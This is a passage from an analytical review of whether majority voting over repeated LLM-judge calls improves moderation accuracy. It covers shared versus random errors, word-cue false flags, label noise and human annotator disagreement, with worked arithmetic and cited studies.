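Testing more items cannot make up for having few categories. Suppose a study has two lexical and three contextual categories, and the prediction is that the lexical ones will gain most. Even if the type of boundary made no difference, this would happen one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose the top two out of five. With five categories of each type, a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in 252. *DialogGuard*, *Safer or Luckier?* and the election study each have five categories, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* has scores for two policy areas.

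Categories also differ in how much a vote could improve accuracy. In the test with 20,000 comments per policy, the best single judgments were 98.7 percent accurate on election misinformation and 87.2 percent on harassment, so a vote could add at most 1.3 points to the first and 12.8 to the second. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models generally detected toxicity best, then offensive language, then hate speech. A vote therefore has fewer errors to correct on toxicity.

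The share of harmful items also differs. Half the items in Luo's test sets were harmful, while hate speech made up a small part of the election posts. The arithmetic of voting shows that this share can change whether voting helps or hurts, so researchers cannot pool gains from such different samples without adjusting for it.

Researchers have also tended to explain a category's result after seeing it. Luo cites lexical boundaries to explain why voting helped little, and Wang and colleagues call the categories with high recall clearly defined. Yet one of those categories, speculation, was where annotators' political ideology made the most difference. A different expectation is just as easy to defend. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system in which nine trained models vote on German tweets, on the reasoning that a vote among models with different errors should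 sharpen fuzzy boundaries. If either result could be explained as natural, researchers need to classify the categories as lexical or contextual before they measure the gain.

A study that has collected 40 judgments of each item can better measure the gain from voting, without making more calls, by comparing the majority's accuracy with the average accuracy of those judgments. That average is the single-call accuracy at the same temperature, so the comparison removes the temperature difference that complicates Luo's results. It is also more precise than comparing the majority with one separate call. If a tenth of the items have a q of 0.7 and the judge never changes its answer on the rest, it needs about 70 percent fewer items to detect the same gain.

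## Whether the kind of boundary determines the kind of error

The lexical-boundary hypothesis is that an LLM judge's errors are mostly random when words determine the category (premise 2) and mostly shared across repeated calls when context does (premise 3). The evidence partly supports premise 3. Support for premise 2 is much weaker, because a misleading word is in the text on every call and can cause the same error each time.

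### When the deciding fact is missing

The sentence "We were hoping for someone younger" may be discrimination in a rejection for an office job, but not when a director is casting a child. Suppose a test set contains this sentence ten times, three from job rejections and seven from castings, and the judge sees only the sentence. All ten inputs are identical, so the judge is equally likely to answer "discrimination" on each.

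If that chance is 20 percent, the judge is right in 20 percent of calls about the rejections and 80 percent of calls about the castings, or 62 percent overall. With enough votes, the majority vote labels every copy "not discrimination", which is right for all seven castings and wrong for all three rejections. More calls can't correct those three errors, because every call lacks the same fact. This is the best argument for premise 3.

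Even so, voting raised accuracy from 62 to 70 percent. Let π be the share of copies that really are discriminatory and r the chance that a call answers "discrimination". With unlimited votes, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} r\,(1-2\pi) & \text{if } r < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ (1-r)\,(2\pi-1) & \text{if } r > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

If the judge never answers "discrimination", r is 0 and voting gains nothing, as expected from premise 3. If it gives that answer in 60 percent of its calls, the majority answer is "discrimination" for every copy, and accuracy falls from 46 to 30 percent. So even when a fact is missing, whether voting helps depends on how consistently the judge gives one answer and whether that answer fits the more common situation.

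### Implications that models misread

Sometimes the text contains everything a well-informed reader needs, but the model misses what the writer implies. If the model lacks the necessary background knowledge, calling it again does not supply that knowledge.

*RTP-LX* (De Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with human annotators on toxic text in 28 languages. The models were good at detecting insults, violence and sexual content, but much worse at detecting bias, identity attacks and microaggressions (subtle slights such as asking someone "where are you really from?").

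The human annotators agreed with each other about as well on the subtle harms as on the others, so the subtle harms were not simply harder for everyone. On the three-point scales, the models often chose the lowest or highest score instead of the middle one. De Wynter and colleagues interpret this as the models overlooking harm that depends on context.

That pattern suggests a consistent tendency, but the experiment didn't test whether a second call would repeat the same mistakes. The models ran at a temperature of zero in May 2024, and newer ones may do better.

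GPT-5 had more trouble detecting implicit hate than explicit hate in *ParsHate* (2026), a test of Persian hate speech detection. Implicit hate made up 7 percent of the hateful texts in the dataset but about 22 percent of those that GPT-5 missed. If the texts it judged had the same mix as the whole dataset, GPT-5 missed implicit hate nearly four times as often as explicit hate. Cultural and historical references were the hardest kind of implicit hate to detect, followed by sarcasm and figurative language.

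A judge with a high miss rate might miss the same texts on every call or different ones each time. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary prompting methods caught between 42 and 59 percent of implicitly hateful texts, but these figures do not show which kind of error the models made.

Scores averaged over many calls provide better evidence, because averaging removes much of the random variation. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) had four language models rate 200 social media comments for toxicity and for ableism (prejudice against disabled people). Each model rated every comment 20 times, and 130 disabled people rated the comments on the same ten-point scales.

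The models' average toxicity scores for openly hostile comments did not differ significantly from the disabled participants' ratings. For comments with implicit bias, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude gave significantly lower scores than the participants. For example, the participants gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity score of 8.40, while Gemini's average was 2.60.

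With an average that low, at most six of Gemini's 20 scores can have been 6 or higher. If scores of 6 or higher counted as toxic, a majority vote would have called the comment harmless. The trials also varied the order of the comments and the wording of the prompt, so this error persisted under more variation than repeated sampling alone would produce.

However, Gemini rated the implicitly biased comments lower on the ableism scale than the disabled participants did, while Claude rated them higher. Both models rated the same comments, so their implied meaning alone cannot determine the direction of the error.

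The size of an error also depends on whose ratings count as correct. Participants without disabilities gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 6.01, while disabled participants gave them 7.07. The errors in the models' toxicity scores would look smaller if measured against the ratings from participants without disabilities.

### How much answers vary on context-dependent tasks

Repeating the same call tests premise 3 more directly. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and assigned each one a category. Across three runs with identical settings, the categories matched about 88 percent of the time on average.

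The judge agreed much less with human annotators than with itself across runs. For stories in Hausa, the F1 score for exact matches was only 0.08, even after a majority vote across judges had combined the passages. Counting partly overlapping passages raised it to about 0.20. Premise 3 predicts this pattern of consistent judgments that differ from the human labels. But the human annotators agreed with each other less than the judge's runs did, so uncertain human labels may explain part of the gap.

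Other results show more variation. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label the same texts five times for cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought such as always expecting the worst. The table gives the agreement among the five runs for two kinds of prompt, measured with a version of kappa that handles more than two sets of labels.

| Model and temperature | First prompt type | Second prompt type |
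|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both models labeled the same texts using the same categories, so the kind of boundary can't explain why GPT-4o's labels varied more. The results also don't show which model would gain more from majority voting.

The judges that Yagubyan tested were also inconsistent on different kinds of questions. When they compared answers to coding questions, GPT-4o-mini went against its own majority verdict in 39 percent of calls and GPT-4.1-mini in 22 percent. On reasoning questions, the figures were 11 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 32 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. There were only 29 questions, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. Still, the results do not support the idea that a category has the same level of random error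 for every model.

The kind of error can change even within one model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off, using about 75,000 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on.

The finding does not carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, where any two wrong answers to the same item are identical. The equivalent question for an LLM judge is whether reasoning makes it repeat a wrong label more often. If it does, majority voting could help less with reasoning on than off, even for the same category and texts.

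### Clear categories leave little to remove

Even if premises 2 and 3 were both true, voting could still help more with context-dependent categories, because judges may make so few errors on clear ones that a vote would have little to correct.

In a clear category, the judge might always be right on 92 percent of the items and have a success probability q of 0.7 on the other 8 percent. Single calls would then be 97.6 percent accurate. All the errors are random, so unlimited votes would remove them all, but accuracy would rise by only 2.4 points.

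Now take a context-dependent category in which q is 0.95 for half of the items, 0.65 for 30 percent and 0.25 for the remaining 20 percent. Single calls are 72 percent accurate. With unlimited votes, the judge gets the first two groups right and the third wrong, so accuracy rises 8 points to 80 percent.

In a third category, the middle group has a q of 0.35 instead of 0.65, and everything else is the same. Single calls are 63 percent accurate, and unlimited votes reduce this to 50 percent, a loss of 13 points. The formula for a majority vote gives the steps in between:

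| Number of votes | Clear category | Context-dependent, middle group at 0.65 | Context-dependent, middle group at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.720 | 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.743 | 0.612 |
| 11 | 0.994 | 0.762 | 0.551 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

The first two categories satisfy both premises. Errors in the clear category are entirely random, while more than half of the errors in the context-dependent category are on items the judge usually gets wrong. Yet the context-dependent category gains more from voting, whatever the number of votes.

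The two context-dependent categories differ only in whether q is above or below one half for the uncertain items. Repeated answers alone would not reveal this difference, because two calls disagree about 46 percent of the time both when q is 0.65 and when it is 0.35.

Clear categories can gain more from voting if they have enough uncertain items. If 40 percent of the items in the clear category had a q of 0.7, single calls would be 88 percent accurate and voting could add 12 points. But a category where the judge's answers vary between calls on 40 percent of the items is not very clear for that judge, even if people find it clear.

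Real judges don't always make fewer errors on the category that seems more lexical. In Luo's *DialogGuard*, DeepSeek made more errors on insults than on discrimination, yet voting barely helped on insults. A lack of errors to correct therefore cannot explain why voting helped so little.

### Word cues can cause shared errors

A recognisable word can pull the judge towards the wrong label, not only towards the right one as in premise 2. The resulting error may then recur on most calls.

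*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports many errors that seem to have this cause. GPT-5 graded 1,250 chatbot responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and disagreed with the human labels on 329 of the 5,000 decisions.

The largest group, with 155 errors, involved texts such as medical, historical or fictional writing. GPT-5 was too strict with some of these and too lenient with others. Another 143 errors, all false alarms, were cases of lexical over-triggering, in which a safe response contained words associated with harm. For example, a refusal of a violent request may mention violence, and advice for someone in a crisis may mention suicide.

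Violence had the most errors of any category, 137, of which 118 were false alarms. This fits poorly with premise 2, since violence often has an obvious vocabulary. The counts by cause are approximate because the two language models that sorted the errors agreed on only 81 percent of them, and a third model decided the rest.

Hu and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-5 repeated each error. When they added different sets of examples to the prompt, on average still only about a quarter of the responses it labeled harmful were actually harmful. GPT-5 kept raising false alarms, but it may not have raised them on the same responses each time.

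Changing a word while keeping the rest of the sentence gives better evidence that the word causes the error. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish hate speech from sentences that merely contained swearing. A complaint about a late train, for instance, may contain a swearword without expressing hatred.

When the researchers masked the swearwords in harmless sentences, accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100 percent. When they added a swearword to the end of harmless sentences without one, accuracy fell considerably, and generally more for the larger language models. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, was less affected.

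These tests do not show whether voting would correct the errors. Suppose a judge has a q of 0.95 on a harmless sentence, and adding a swearword lowers q to 0.7. The judge makes more mistakes, but a majority vote can remove most of them. If the swearword lowers q to 0.3 instead, the vote will usually be wrong. A word cue can therefore produce either kind of error, depending on how strongly the model responds to it.

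Swearing is also a misleading cue here because the category is hate speech. If the rule were "no swearing", those words would be enough to determine the correct label. A moderation team therefore can't assume that a model's response to a word will suit every category.

Yue's study of Claude Haiku 5.5 gives the clearest evidence that word cues can cause errors that repeat. Haiku labelled 22 percent of about 1.25 million news comments toxic, while human raters called 7.6 percent toxic. By the raters' standard, Haiku wrongly flagged at least 14 percent of all comments. Yet its label changed on only about 2.4 percent of the comments it labelled again.

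That small rate of change limits how many errors voting could correct. Voting can improve accuracy on an item only if its q is above one half, and then by at most 1 − q. The chance that two calls about the item disagree, 2q(1 − q), is at least as large as that maximum gain. So if repeated calls are independent for each comment, no number of votes could have raised Haiku's accuracy by more than about 2.4 points under the same settings, and most of its false flags must have been shared errors.

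The word "you" explains many of these false positives. Among comments that the human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12 percent of those with no second-person words and 51 percent of those with four or more. The difference was nearly as large among comments that no human rater had called toxic or marked as a particular kind of toxicity.

Editing the comments showed that the pronoun itself affects the verdict. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. Haiku also called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic but accepted the comment when "You're" was changed to "They're".

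Other models had the same weakness. Yue adjusted seven language models so that each flagged as many comments as the human raters did. Every model was still at least three times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with four or more second-person words as one with none.

Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often. Toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the human labels. Among replies, the gap between the two trends grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level when Haiku could see the comment being answered, so missing context does not fully explain the bias.

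A defender of premise 2 could object that the premise concerns insults and slurs, not words like "you". But most readers can tell from the words alone that "I recommend you also read this awesome article" is harmless. If a judge repeatedly calls it toxic, the error is not random, even though the boundary is lexical.

Slurs can cause the same problem. One comment in the ableism study objected to the use of a slur against people with dwarfism and explained that it still hurts them. The disabled participants rated the comment 1.33 out of 10 for ableism on average. Claude's average over 20 trials was 6.6, and Llama's was 6.0. Averaging did not remove the error, even though the slur is a highly recognisable word.

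Different models can also make the same mistake about toxicity. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) compares labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 with labels that experts had settled. All three models missed the same 14.2 percent of the toxic texts and flagged the same 4.3 percent of the non-toxic ones.

If the models had made their errors independently, all three would have failed together much less often. On average, they missed about 40 percent of toxic texts and wrongly flagged about 14 percent of non-toxic ones. At those rates, if errors were independent, at most 6.4 percent of toxic texts would have been missed by all three models, and at most 0.3 percent of non-toxic texts would have been wrongly flagged by all three.

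These votes come from different models rather than repeated samples from one, and the models are several years old. But if three separately run models often fail on the same toxic texts, some feature of the texts or the labels probably causes the shared errors. That feature would still be present when one model classifies the same text repeatedly.

### Steadier verdicts on violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares verdicts on two kinds of chatbot response. Some responses answered requests about violence, self-harm and similar topics, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped with automated decisions such as hiring. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe.

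The researchers translated the requests and responses from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. These are the results for the question about safety:

| Judge | Regulated advice and decisions: alpha | Regulated advice and decisions: matching verdicts | Violence and similar topics: alpha | Violence and similar topics: matching verdicts |
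|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 87.3% | 0.80 | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined | 100% | 0.50 | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 80.0% | 0.76 | 93.8% |
| Command A | 0.09 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 98.1% | 0.79 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 98.8% | 0.75 | 95.5% |

Alpha was higher on violence for all five judges that have a value for both sets, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are more reliable on overt harm. This may not support the hypothesis about voting, which requires errors on overt harm to vary between calls. If verdicts on overt harm are steadier, voting has less variation between calls to average out.

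The two measures also differ on regulated advice. Four of the six judges had a higher share of matching verdicts on it than on violence, but alpha was low for some of them because they gave nearly every response the same verdict, so chance alone would produce high agreement. The share of matching verdicts matters more for voting, because a vote can only correct a verdict that sometimes changes.

The study varied the language of the texts and did not test how much a judge's answers vary over repeated runs on the same text. A judge could give different verdicts on a text and its translation, yet give the same verdict on each version every time. The researchers also compared ten rewordings of each English response, but only for regulated advice, so that test cannot show whether the results differ for violence.

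In the regulated-advice set, chance-corrected agreement was generally higher on questions that a judge could answer from explicit text. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 on whether the response explained its decision. On whether the response was culturally sensitive, alpha was below 0.4 for four of the five judges with a value. This fits the idea that visible cues make a judge more consistent, but the study had no reference labels, so consistent verdicts could still be wrong.

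In one case, Gemini called the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English version safe although it lacked them too. Warnings are easy to recognise when they are present, but a missing warning is easier to overlook because nothing in the text marks it. A question about explicit text can therefore be hard when the answer depends on something the response leaves out.

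GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict to every response about regulated advice, in every language. Claude Haiku called most of the English responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges called far fewer unsafe. These disagreements come from different definitions of "safe", and asking either model again would probably not resolve them.

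## When the human labels are themselves uncertain

As the number of calls grows, a majority vote settles on the label that the model gives most often. Describing this as an improvement assumes that the reference label is worth matching. For example, a judge might label the shop notice about a discount for customers under 25 discriminatory in 60 percent of its calls. With unlimited votes, the majority label will be "discriminatory" whichever label the dataset's annotators chose. Accuracy on this item therefore rises from 60 percent toward 100 if the annotators also labeled the notice discriminatory, and falls from 40 percent toward zero if they labeled it harmless.

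### How wrong labels hide a gain

The simplest problem is a reference label that is plainly wrong, for instance because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Suppose a share η of the labels in a yes-or-no test set is wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judge's own. A judge with true accuracy A can match a label because both are right or because both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. Its measured accuracy is therefore

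$$A_{\text{measured}} = A(1-\eta) + (1-A)\,\eta = \eta + A(1-2\eta)$$

This holds for the vote and for single calls alike. Subtracting one from the other gives the measured vote gain, where Δ is the true gain:

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta\,(1-2\eta)$$

Here is what happens to a true gain of five points:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Measured gain (points) | Items needed to detect it, relative to perfect labels |
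|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The number of items needed to detect the gain from voting grows quickly because wrong labels shrink the measured gain but not the chance variation around it. The variation stays because the labels don't affect how many items the vote and the single call disagree on.

If 5 percent of the toxicity labels and 30 percent of the discrimination labels were wrong, a true gain of five points on both would appear as 4.5 points on toxicity and 2 on discrimination. A researcher could easily take that difference as support for the lexical-boundary hypothesis. Luo's *DialogGuard* scored its judges against fixed labels for each reply, so its results can't show how much label errors changed the measured gains.

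Wrong labels also make random error look like shared error. If a judge is right in 95 percent of its calls about every item, its within-item correlation ρ is 0. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong, the judge will seem to be wrong in 95 percent of its calls about the mislabeled items, and the measured ρ rises to 0.61. So if a study finds more repeated errors on psychological harm than on toxicity, as premise 3 predicts, the reason may be that the labels for psychological harm are less accurate.

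### People and models find the same texts hard

The formula requires label errors to be unrelated to the judge's errors. That is unlikely, because people and models tend to have trouble with the same texts.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the texts separately, using the same written rules. One task, for example, was to decide whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, the models matched a given researcher about 89 percent of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66 percent of the time when they disagreed.

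When three people choose between two labels and two of them disagree, the third is always in the majority. The 66 percent therefore means that the models matched the majority label on only about two thirds of the texts on which the researchers disagreed. Many datasets use this kind of two-to-one majority as the reference label.

The models also disagreed with each other more on those texts. In the same seven studies, two randomly picked models gave different labels about 7.5 percent of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25 percent of the time when they were split.

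Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found a similar pattern in material closer to moderation. Three models labelled comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with a given annotator. This is partly arithmetic, since no label can match most annotators when they are evenly split. The same problem doesn't affect the disagreement between models that Nakamura and colleagues measured, because they didn't use any human label as the standard.

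This overlap can shrink the measured vote gain more than the overall share of wrong labels suggests, because the gain depends only on items where the vote and the single call differ. The judge is unsure about most of those items, and people may be too. Suppose 5 percent of all labels are wrong, but 30 percent are wrong among the items that voting changes. A true gain of five points then appears as about two points, instead of the 4.5 that the overall rate implies.

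If people and the model make the same mistake, the measured gain from voting can have the wrong sign. Suppose the reply "Great argument!" is sarcastic and toxic, but annotators who saw it without context labelled it harmless. If a judge labels it toxic in 30 percent of calls, a majority vote over unlimited calls lowers true accuracy on this item from 30 percent to zero, while measured accuracy rises from 70 to 100 percent. Label errors unrelated to the model's mistakes could reverse the sign only if more than half the labels were wrong.

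### Why people disagree

People may disagree because someone was careless, because the definition leaves the case open, or because they hold different views. The formula applies only to carelessness, and only if lapses are equally likely on all items.

Carelessness is also the easiest problem to fix, since a majority vote among several annotators cancels independent lapses just as it cancels a model's random errors. But carelessness rarely explains all the disagreement between annotators. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 crowdworkers label some of the same texts as the models. The chance that two workers disagreed was 14 percentage points higher on the texts the models disagreed about most than on those they disagreed about least. Carelessness alone would have caused about as much disagreement on both.

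*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a task may not have a single correct answer. A task is ambiguous if the context doesn't reveal what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". The shop notice is a vague case because the answer depends on what counts as unfair. In one of the political science tasks, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale once they had clearer rules.

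Vague definitions tend to cause disagreements over whole groups of similar items. If the annotators consider age discounts fair, they will label every notice of an age discount harmless. An LLM judge that classifies these discounts as unfair will be marked wrong on all of those notices, on nearly every call. Adding votes will not change that, and neither will adding annotators who interpret the definition the same way.

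People can also understand a definition the same way and still disagree about what is offensive. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, cite research linking disagreement to annotators' identity and their political and religious beliefs. They argue that the usual practice of taking the majority label from three to five people hides such differences.

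Suppose 60 percent of a population would call a joke offensive and 40 percent would not. A random panel of three, deciding by majority vote, will return the minority view 35 percent of the time, and two such panels will give different labels 46 percent of the time. A panel of 11 will still return the minority view 25 percent of the time. Much larger panels will almost always return the majority view, but that does not make the other 40 percent mistaken.

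Labels can depend on who the annotators are. In the ableism study by Phutane and colleagues, disabled people rated the same comments as more toxic than other participants did. Brown and colleagues, however, found only small differences by gender, race and education, with no consistent direction. For example, the models agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. Such broad demographic groups may not reveal a difference that depends on being the target of a remark.

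### An attempt to separate the task's errors from the model's

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, divide a model's errors by source. (This is not the Xu group that studied images of disabled people.) They use "systematic" for errors from ambiguity in the task, because people and models should both make them. They use "random" for errors that come from the model, including those from technical instability. This division resembles premises 2 and 3.

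The study used four tasks with ordered labels, such as rating the grammar of a sentence on four levels. Two education graduate students labelled up to 40 items per task from the same instructions as the models, and the main results use 20. The researchers then compared both with established labels, and counted mistakes of one level separately from larger ones. For each size of mistake, let h be the students' error rate and m the model's. The part of m that they attribute to the task is

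$$m_{\text{task}} = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

and the rest belongs to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5, but the part attributed to the task differed by less than one percentage point on every task. It also stayed about the same across prompting methods, one of which was a majority vote over five answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts mainly reduce the model's own errors.

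The formula produces much of this stability by itself. If h is 20 percent and m falls from 40 to 30 percent, the task's part falls only from 13.3 to 12 percent, while the model's part falls from 26.7 to 18 percent. The formula uses only the two error rates, not which items were wrong, so the result would be the same even if the entire improvement had come on items that also confuse people.

The two categories also do not match what voting can correct. Claude Haiku's habit of flagging the word "you" would count as random because it comes from the model, but Haiku repeats it on most calls, so voting would not remove it. An ambiguous item with a success probability q of 0.55 would count as systematic, although enough votes would get it right. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some tasks limit how well a model can match human labels, but weak evidence about voting.

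### Items with more than one acceptable label

Sometimes one rater considers both labels reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking about such items. Under forced choice, a rater has to pick "toxic" or "not toxic". With a response set, the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply, including both.

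The difference can change the final label. Suppose 30 percent of raters choose "toxic" under forced choice and 70 percent choose "not toxic". Let β be the chance that someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If β is 0.3, the share of raters who accept "toxic" is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 51 percent. So a majority accept "toxic" for a comment that the forced-choice vote labels "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers alone are not enough to determine β, unless the instructions specify what to do when both labels fit.

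They then tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, calling each model ten times per item under both ways of asking. The models resolved doubtful cases very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

The researchers also used various measures of agreement with people to pick the best judge, then checked how well its decisions to allow or suppress a text matched human decisions. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when they scored the judges against forced-choice labels, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. Mistral Small came first when they used response sets instead, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The published abstract of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and gives 31 percent as the largest shortfall.

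These rankings depend on assumed values of β. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels from people, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by trying values in the range they had found for the models. The experiment therefore shows that relying on forced-choice labels can lead to picking a bad judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

That work did not compare votes with single calls, but the two are in effect rival judges, so forced-choice labels could also rank them in the wrong order. When both labels are acceptable for an item, a judge that switches between them isn't making an error, so a vote has nothing to correct. A study with forced-choice labels will still record a gain or a loss on that item, depending on which label the annotators happened to choose.

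### Does a model's 60:40 split mean that people split 60:40?

An LLM judge could estimate how people would divide between labels instead of choosing one label. Repeated sampling seems to provide this estimate automatically. If a judge flags a comment in six out of ten calls, perhaps 60 percent of people would flag it too.

The split in an LLM judge's repeated votes may not reflect how much people disagree. Raising the sampling temperature brings the split closer to even without changing people's opinions of the comment. The judge's votes can also split over slang that every human reader understands, or mostly agree about a joke that divides human readers.

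Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared asking a model ten times for the label most people would choose with asking it directly what share of annotators would say yes. They made 120 such comparisons, keeping everything else the same.

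The direct estimate was closer to the true human share in 92.5 percent of the comparisons on randomly chosen texts and in 98.3 percent on texts that strongly divided people. Sampling predicted the majority label better in about 70 percent of the comparisons.

The wording of the question explains much of this. If a model predicts with high confidence that 60 percent of people would call a post hateful, it should answer "hateful" every time it is asked for the most common label. Ten identical answers would then correctly identify the majority label without showing that 40 percent of people disagree. Asking for the correct label in a moderation prompt creates a similar problem, because the question isn't about how much people disagree.

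On hate speech, the best correlation between a language model's direct estimates of disagreement and the actual disagreement was 0.46. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, across four temperatures. They then measured how spread out the models' answers and the human labels were for each comment. The correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.24.

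Each comment has only three to five human labels, so their spread is a rough estimate of human disagreement, which lowers any correlation with it. But a small model trained on the same dataset reached a correlation of 0.47 with the same labels, so the small number of labels can't be the whole explanation. That model may have had an advantage if its training data included some of the test comments. Inoshita and colleagues state that human disagreement and temperature sampling are different phenomena.

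Their study also offers some support for the idea that wording matters. They scored each of 28 emotion categories on how closely its texts resembled the name of the emotion and how often those texts contained a word from an emotion lexicon. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with how well models agreed with people. Agreement was high for gratitude and love, and low for approval and realization. The lexicon measure alone correlated at only 0.28, which could be due to chance. High agreement also does not imply a large gain from voting.

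Disagreement among a model's repeated judgments is weakly but positively correlated with disagreement among human labelers, so a split vote can still help a team choose items for human review. Nakamura and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one model can help identify ambiguous texts, though some models are more useful for this than others.

### Moderation still needs a decision

Even with a perfect estimate of human opinion, a moderator must still decide whether to allow or suppress a post. One could therefore argue that a single label is what matters.

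Guerdan and colleagues accept that a decision is needed but let whoever uses the judge choose what share of raters must consider the label "toxic" reasonable before the system suppresses a text. A children's platform might set the threshold at 20 percent and a political forum at 60.

A majority vote over repeated calls also has a threshold, but it applies to the model's answers, and half of a model's calls need not correspond to any particular share of people. Suppose 40 percent of readers would find a post hateful, and the judge labels it hateful in 10 percent of its calls. The children's platform would want to suppress the post, but a majority vote will almost always allow it, and adding more calls makes that outcome even more likely.

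A platform can also settle disputed cases by rule. If its policy permits age discounts, the shop notice has a correct label on that platform, however much the public disagrees. Labels from staff trained in the policy are then a better reference than labels from crowdworkers, and majority voting improves the judge for that platform if it moves the judge's answers towards the staff labels.

Where no such rule exists, a researcher can report a range for the vote gain. Nakamura and colleagues report such a range for the share of texts in a category, by counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. To apply this to voting, suppose a vote changes 60 labels in a test of 1,000 items. On clear items it corrects 30 errors and introduces 10, and the other 20 changes are on disputed items. The gain then ranges from zero, if all 20 disputed changes are for the worse, to four percentage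 points, if all are for the better.

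## Changing the prompt, model, definition or context instead of resampling

Repeated calls to one LLM judge use the same prompt, model, category definition and context. If one of these causes an error, for example because the context leaves something out, more calls will mostly repeat the error, but changing that part of the setup might remove it.

Suppose a judge is right about an item with probability q₁ under one wording of the prompt and q₂ under another. Let D₁₁ be the chance that two calls with the first wording give different labels, D₂₂ the same for the second wording, and D₁₂ the chance that one call with each wording gives different labels. For yes-or-no labels and independent calls,

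$$D_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{11} + D_{22}) + (q_1 - q_2)^2$$

The first term is the variation that repeated sampling produces anyway, and the second is the variation that the new wording adds. The formula also holds for two models, two definitions, or a text with and without its context.

Adding variation can make a majority vote more or less accurate. Suppose the usual prompt wording has a probability q of 0.2 of producing the correct label for an item, and four other wordings each have a q of 0.8. Five calls with the usual wording produce a correct majority 6 percent of the time, while one call with each of the five wordings does so 85 percent of the time. If the usual wording instead has a q of 0.8 and the other four have a q of 0.2, mixing the wordings lowers the figure from 94 to 15 percent. If q is 0.2 under every wording, mixing them makes no difference.

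### Rewording the prompt

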